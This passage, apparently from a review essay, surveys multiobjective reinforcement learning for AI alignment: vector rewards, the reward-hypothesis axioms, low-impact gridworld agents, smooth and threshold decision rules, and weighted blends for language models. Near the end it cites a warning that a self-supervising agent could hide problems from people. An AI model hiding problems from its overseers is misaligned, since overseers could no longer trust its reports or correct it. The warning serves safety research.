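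One of their examples has two situations and two actions. The agent should take a different action in each situation, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which. Any scalar reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action in both situations.

Miura (2023) showed in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that two rewards solve this problem. The second action earns +1 on one objective and −1 on the other, while the first action earns nothing. The agent must keep the first total at 2 or more and the second at −8 or more. With Miura's discounting, always taking the second action gives totals of 10 and −10, which breaks the second limit, and never taking it breaks the first. The totals for the two acceptable policies fall between these extremes and meet both limits.

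Miura proved that any set of acceptable deterministic policies can be separated from the unacceptable ones by some list of rewards, each with a minimum, provided that no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one in practice. This is good evidence that vector rewards can express more than scalar ones, although the guarantee allows up to as many objectives as there are unacceptable policies. A list that long would be no easier to design or explain than a scalar reward. Miura doesn't cite the 2018 paper.

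### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis, an older claim by Richard Sutton, underlies these results. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. *Reward is enough* made a related but different claim about how intelligence arises.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither confirmed nor refuted Sutton's claim but worked out which goals it fits. They cite neither the 2018 paper nor the 2022 reply. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, where each lottery gives various histories with known probabilities. They then list five conditions, or axioms:

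- **Completeness:** For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** If it prefers an apple to a banana, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting chocolate instead.
- **Continuity:** If it ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** Putting the same step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

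Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if all five axioms hold. The discount on future rewards may vary from step to step.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They already guarantee a single number for every history, but a reward based on that number may depend on everything that has happened so far. With the fifth axiom, the reward no longer needs to depend on earlier events.

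This division helps sort the rules in the 2018 paper. In Vamplew and Foale's two-step example, the aim is to raise the smaller of two totals, and the agent's preference between the same two futures reverses depending on the first step. This goal breaks the fifth axiom, because a factor between 0 and 1 can shrink a difference but can't reverse it. It satisfies the other four, because each history can be scored by the smaller of its two totals. One number is therefore enough here if the agent has a memory. Rules applied to averages can also break independence and continuity, and giving the agent a memory doesn't fix that.

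### Are goals with limits irrational?

Bowling and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an agent that makes two moves, each left or right. It has to maximise one reward while keeping the average of another at zero or above. Moving left twice breaks the limit, so the agent ranks it below a lottery that respects the limit. If each option is mixed equally with moving right twice, both mixtures respect the limit, and the agent prefers the one containing "left twice" because it earns more of the first reward. This reversal violates the independence axiom. They give a similar example for the continuity axiom.

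The care robot breaks both axioms in the same way if it must keep average autonomy at 0.5 or above and then maximise compliance. It ranks leaving the patient alone (a2) above insisting (a1), because insisting breaks the limit. Mixing each option equally with a2 reverses the order. Mixing a2 with itself gives a2, with a compliance of 0.5, while mixing a1 with a2 gives the fair coin, with a compliance of 0.75.

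The robot's ranking violates continuity. The robot prefers the fair coin to persuasion and persuasion to insisting, but no mixture of the coin and insisting is exactly as good as persuasion. Adding even a tiny extra chance of insisting to the coin lowers average autonomy below 0.5, which makes the mixture worse than persuasion.

One reading is that such goals are irrational. Bowling and colleagues support this reading with a further condition, sequential consistency, which says that the best way to continue should not depend on things that could have happened but didn't. They think this condition is much harder to reject than independence, and limits on averages violate it. If the robot's coin lands on "insist", the chance of the other result is gone, and only that chance made insisting acceptable. A robot that applied its rule afresh would toss the coin again instead of insisting. This is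 a serious objection to any rule that treats one patient's autonomy as compensation for overruling another.

The other reading is that the axioms are too strict for duties and limits. Continuity requires a break-even point, but a nurse who would never restrain a competent patient for the sake of compliance doesn't have one. Bowling and colleagues note that Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 to develop a theory of utilities with several dimensions. They also acknowledge that completeness excludes people who cannot compare values such as justice and mercy.

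Absolute limits also cause a problem, because almost anything a robot does carries some chance of harm. An agent that always puts reducing this chance first would hardly ever get to its second objective. A designer could instead accept harm up to some probability, say one in a thousand. But a probability is an average, so this limit can also violate the independence axiom. Safety standards often use such limits, and a regulator might reasonably keep them and give up the axiom.

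## Systems built on separate objectives

Three of Mummery's four co-authors, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, later tested the proposal on working agents. Their 2021 paper with other colleagues, *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, cites the 2018 paper and presents its agents as an application of MOMEU. Each agent has two objectives: to finish a task and to leave everything else as it was.

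The second objective comes from a 2016 proposal by Dario Amodei and other safety researchers. People rarely want a robot to disturb things it doesn't need to touch for its task, so a general penalty for disturbance might prevent harms that the designers forgot to list. In the 2021 study, the penalty is based on changes in the agent's surroundings. For example, an agent that opens a door loses a point and gets it back by closing the door, so its total depends on how it leaves things at the end.

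The test worlds are tiny grids. In one, called Doors, the shortest route to the goal passes through two doors. It takes six moves if the agent leaves them open and eight if it closes them, while a detour around them takes ten. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal and doing so quickly, but the researchers judge it by a hidden score that also deducts points for open doors. In Sokoban, named after a puzzle game, a box blocks the way. The agent can quickly push it into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take longer and push it somewhere it can be moved back from. In two further tasks, the agent delivers bottles and sometimes drops one, but dropped bottles break in only one of the tasks.

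Vamplew and colleagues compared an ordinary single-objective agent with agents that used several rules based on lexicographic ordering. The most successful rule puts a threshold on impact and then maximises the task reward.

They also found a problem that earlier work had not reported. A learning agent can only estimate how well each action will do, and a threshold can turn a small error into a different decision. If the care robot requires an autonomy score of at least 0.5 and estimates persuasion at 0.49 instead of its true 0.50, it rejects persuasion and leaves the patient alone. With a weighted sum, an error of 0.01 changes the decision only when two options are almost tied. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* later found that noisy estimates critically affect whether such agents settle on a stable policy.

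### A rule without a threshold

Thresholds can also make an agent stop doing anything useful. For example, an agent carrying two bottles has a 10% chance of dropping one on the way and still makes many random moves early in training, so every action that would finish the job can look too risky. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) tried to avoid this with a smooth rule in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*. None of them co-wrote the 2018 paper, which they cite, but Vamplew gave them his code and commented on their manuscript.

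Their best rule transforms the score on each objective and adds up the results. A gain of x counts as ln(x + 1), and a loss of x counts as 1 − eˣ, so a gain of 3 adds about 1.4, while a loss of 3 subtracts about 19. One bad result can outweigh several good ones, much as under maximin, but every objective still affects the total.

Smith and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 rounds and repeated this 100 times. In the task with breakable bottles, the smooth rule averaged 6.54 on the hidden score during training, against 1.81 for the threshold rule. A robot learning among real bottles would therefore break fewer of them with the smooth rule. To test whether smoothness explained the difference, they rounded the impact scores before applying the smooth rule. Its average fell to 4.08 when they rounded to the nearest 1 and to 1.39 when they rounded to the nearest 100.

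The results after training are less favourable to it. The table gives the average hidden scores. The last column comes from a test in which Smith and colleagues multiplied the impact reward by 100 before adding it to the task reward.

| Task | Equal-weight sum | Smooth rule | Threshold rule | Sum with impact × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.42 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.70 | 43.64 | 43.63 | 43.62 |
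| Doors | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −4.00 | 4.36 | 40.00 | 40.00 |

In Sokoban the smooth rule usually failed. Pushing the box into the corner scores −4 and the careful route scores 40, so 100 runs would average 4.36, the rule's result, if only 19 took the careful route. The team's 2021 workshop paper, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, had concluded that the smooth rule did not clearly underperform in any task. It reported a Sokoban average during training of 11.06 for the smooth rule, slightly above the threshold rule's 10.91. The journal version gives −10.29 for the smooth rule and 10.76 for the threshold rule.

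The last column poses a problem for the 2018 argument. A sum with a weight of 100 on impact is linear, yet it matches the threshold rule in all four tasks. In Doors, for example, leaving the doors open saves two moves, worth 2 points, and loses 1 point for impact, so an equal-weight sum leaves them open. Any weight above 2 on impact should reverse that. These tasks can't show that a non-linear rule is necessary, because their trade-off curves don't have the kind of dent that prevents a linear sum from selecting the care robot's compromise.

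The experiments by Smith and colleagues do support another of the 2018 paper's claims, that a separate limit still works when the task changes. When they multiplied the task reward by 100 and left the impact reward unchanged, the threshold rule still scored 36, 43 and 40 in Breakable Bottles, Doors and Sokoban, while the equal-weight sum scored about 16, 25 and −4. The same change would cancel out a carefully chosen weight of 100 on the impact reward. However, the threshold depends on the scale of the impact reward. When the researchers divided that reward by 100, the threshold rule left the doors open and pushed the box into the corner.

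### Food, drink and gold

Another experiment by Smith and colleagues more closely resembles the care robot's problem. An agent moves between a food source and a drink source, and its stock of each falls while it collects the other. An agent using a linear sum settled on one resource, because moving between them reduces the total. Agents using the smooth rule reached a compromise, as did agents using an older exponential rule by the roboticist Matthias Rolf, which gives almost no credit for gains beyond a certain point.

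The researchers then added gold, which never runs down. When visiting the gold tile was worth 16 times as much as visiting the food tile, the smooth rule earned close to 100 points of gold per 1,000 steps, far more than Rolf's rule, while food and drink averaged about −2. Smith and colleagues count this as a success, since the agent gave up a little for a large gain. But an animal that steadily loses water can't make up for it with gold. A smooth rule guarantees no minimum for any objective, because a large enough gain on one can outweigh a loss on another. A designer who wants that guarantee still needs a threshold.

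A commenter on the team's forum post, *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, asked whether the approach was just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. This is largely true of the smooth rule, which produces a single number. The commenter still saw transparency and adjustability as advantages of vectors, whatever formula is used.

### When a large enough weight will do

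In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2022), Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues deliberately returned to a single reward. Their article does not cite the 2018 paper, although both appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology*.

They define a moral value as a set of norms, which forbid, permit or require actions, together with a score from −1 to 1 for how praiseworthy each action is. The score lets them represent acts that are good but not obligatory. In their example the value is civility. An agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking the path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another pedestrian, or carry it to a bin and arrive later. The agent earns 20 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 for every other step. On the ethical objective, it loses 1 point for hitting the pedestrian and earns 1 for using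 the bin.

The researchers first used a multiobjective method to find every policy that is best for some weight on the ethical objective. There were three. The scores below are lower than the raw rewards because later rewards count for less.

| Policy | Own goal | Ethical objective | Best when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting the pedestrian | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
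| Use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

Compared with only avoiding the pedestrian, using the bin lowers the agent's score on its own goal by 0.84 and raises its score on the ethical objective by 0.12. Using the bin is therefore the best choice whenever the ethical objective has a weight above 7 (0.84 divided by 0.12). Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose 7.1, combined the two rewards into one and trained an ordinary scalar agent with Q-learning, a standard method. Its scores settled within 1,500 rounds, and it learned to use the bin.

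They also proved that a sufficient weight exists in any finite environment where fully ethical behaviour is possible. This qualifies the 2018 paper's pessimism about weights. If ethics should come first and the agent's own goal second, the desired policy lies at the ethical end of the Pareto front, and a heavy enough weight will reach it. Weights still can't reach the care robot's compromise, because it lies in a concave part of the front. The result is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem that no scalar reward can reproduce a lexicographic ranking of all policies, because here the reward only has to identify the best policy.

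The method still depends on keeping the objectives separate at the start, since designers find the weight by examining the separate scores. They also have to repeat it when the rewards change. If every reward for the agent's own goal doubled, the necessary weight would rise from 7 to 14. The guarantee applies only to the agent's final policy, so during training the agent can still throw rubbish at people and incur the penalty. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues handled only one moral value. They left conflicts between several values, the main concern of the 2018 paper, to future work and suggested ranking the values in advance.

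### Blending language models

Most of the recent work on separate objectives concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict these choices, and then tune the language model to score well on it. The usual reward model combines helpfulness, honesty and other qualities into one number.

Rewarded Soups, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early way to keep such qualities apart. Developers tune a separate copy of one pretrained model for each objective, perhaps one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. To get a compromise, they average the copies' parameters, the numbers that make up each model. If a parameter is 0.2 in one copy and 0.6 in the other, an even blend sets it to 0.4. A user who wants more caution can have a blend weighted 30% toward helpfulness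 and 70% toward harmlessness without further training.

This form of multi-policy learning requires little training, because two tuned copies can be blended into a range of models. But the blend is a linear average of their parameters, so an equal blend does not necessarily behave like a midpoint between the two copies.

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) uses one shared model with several output layers, one per objective. Each layer learns from its own pairs of better and worse answers. When the model generates text, every layer scores the possible next words, and the system adds up the scores using weights the user can change. It can also use just one layer. The paper's review of earlier work on multiobjective alignment does not mention the 2018 paper.

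They tested the system on mathematics, on human values such as helpfulness and honesty, and on tutoring. They report that it improved several objectives at once with limited interference, and that changing the weights moved its behaviour smoothly towards the chosen objective while other measures stayed stable. These results give some support to the claim that people should be able to adjust a trade-off after training. They are weaker evidence against adding objectives together, because the shared part of the model learns from a weighted sum of the layers' errors and the user's setting is another weighted sum. The full system also includes a separate model that scores partial answers and steers the writing step by step, so an overall improvement would not show how much the separate outputs contributed.

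Shen and colleagues found that this steering helped most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics. For subjective qualities, training on several objectives helped more.

### Three meanings of pluralism

Adjustable models raise the question of who gets to adjust them. Pluralistic alignment tries to make AI systems serve people who hold different and conflicting values. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, connected this approach to their own field, citing the 2018 paper as the starting point. They took three goals from a 2024 paper by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues and matched each with a multiobjective technique.

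One goal is for a system to account for several values, such as personal freedom and social harmony. A vector reward does this directly, with one entry per value. Another goal is steerability, meaning that users can change the balance between these values, which multi-policy learning allows.

The remaining goal, jury pluralism, is to respect everyone a decision affects. Each entry in the vector can stand for a person instead of a value, and a welfare function combines the entries. Vamplew and colleagues discuss two functions that favour the worse off. The generalised Gini function sorts people from worst off to best off and gives the worst off the largest weight. Nash welfare multiplies the scores of all n people and takes the nth root of the product.

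The choice between Gini and Nash welfare matters when people use different scales. Suppose two people can receive (9, 1) or (4, 4). With Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the lopsided option scores 2.6 and the even one 4. Nash welfare gives 3 and 4, so both functions choose the even split. Now suppose the first person reports every benefit as ten times larger, which makes the options (90, 1) and (40, 4). The Gini scores become 18.8 and 11.2, so the Gini function switches to the lopsided option. The Nash scores become about 9.5 and 12.6, so Nash welfare still chooses the original even split. A system that learns from people's own ratings would face this problem constantly, because some people rate everything more strongly than others.

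Vamplew and colleagues also sketch a system that would meet all three goals. Its vector would hold values, each person would have their own utility function over those values, and a welfare function would combine the results. In 2024 they knew of no multiobjective agent that did this.

### The number of objectives

Such a system would need many objectives. The 2024 paper acknowledges that most MORL research considers only two to four, and that most existing methods are efficient only for small numbers. A system with one objective for each value in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values would need ten, and a system with one for each person in a town might need thousands.

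The number of possible weightings grows quickly with the number of objectives. A developer who tries every set of weights in steps of one tenth has 11 combinations to test with two objectives, 286 with four and 92,378 with ten. Rewarded Soups avoids most of this work because it needs only ten tuned copies for ten objectives, and Vamplew and colleagues cite it as the kind of innovation that larger problems may require. They also mention a language-model system that balances 19 objectives, including honesty, safety and length, and adjusts the balance to the context. Handling many objectives is therefore not always impractical, but the systems that scale well tend to combine objectives linearly, which was the main technical approach criticized in the 2018 paper.

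More objectives also make a system harder to set up and to understand. Smith and colleagues warn in their forum post that the number of ways objectives can interact grows exponentially, so separate objectives may not make an agent's behaviour easier to predict. Someone has to put all the objectives on comparable scales, or one will dominate.

### Where objectives and trade-offs come from

The objectives in these experiments come from very different sources. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues wrote the norms of civility by hand. The low-impact agents use a general measure of disturbance, which doesn't require people to judge each object but treats any change the same way, whether or not anyone minds it.

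For qualities such as how engaging a tutor is, Shen and colleagues use another language model as a judge, adjusted to match a small number of human ratings. Where possible, they generate several continuations from each step of an answer and label the step good if the judge rates more than half of them favourably. In tutoring, continuations would require real students, so the judge rates the conversation so far, and the labels are less reliable. These objectives are only as good as the judge's ratings, so if the judge scores flattery as engagement, the objective labelled engagement will reward flattery.

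Asking people directly is slower, and the choice of participants matters. The PRISM project collected ratings of chatbot answers from a more varied group than earlier datasets had. Participants scored qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity, and said how much each mattered to them. Vamplew and colleagues note that this data could supply the objectives, as well as a utility function for each participant. However, all the material is in English, and the participants were online workers.

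Even with good objectives, someone has to set the trade-off between them. A utility function fixed in advance may represent the average person and neglect minorities. People could instead vote on a set of learned policies, but Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that this takes time and has the known problems of voting systems.

For a single user, the agent could try to work out the trade-off itself. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), which cites the 2018 paper, proposes an agent that starts with a default policy, watches the user's face and listens to their tone, and switches to another policy if the user seems unhappy. The agent thus takes over the reviewing in the review-and-adjust cycle described earlier. It can jump to the policy that best fits its new estimate or move in small steps along the Pareto front, which is slower but less startling. It could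 also store a profile for each member of a household.

The paper describes a framework and reports no experiment, but Harland and some of the same colleagues had built a related agent in 2023. That agent learned a set of policies. When it detected that a person was displeased, it apologised, revised its estimate of the person's preferences and chose a different policy.

The method works only if the robot reads the patient's reaction correctly. If a care robot reminds a patient to take a pill and the patient winces, the cause could be the reminder, the taste of the pill or a sore back. Only the first is a reason to give autonomy more weight. Harland and colleagues list the robot's ability to identify the cause as one of their two main assumptions, and they warn that an agent supervising itself could hide problems from people. The robot also learns only from mistakes it has already made. By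 the time it notices a frown, it has already overruled the patient, so they suggest that such systems may also need to explain themselves and make amends.
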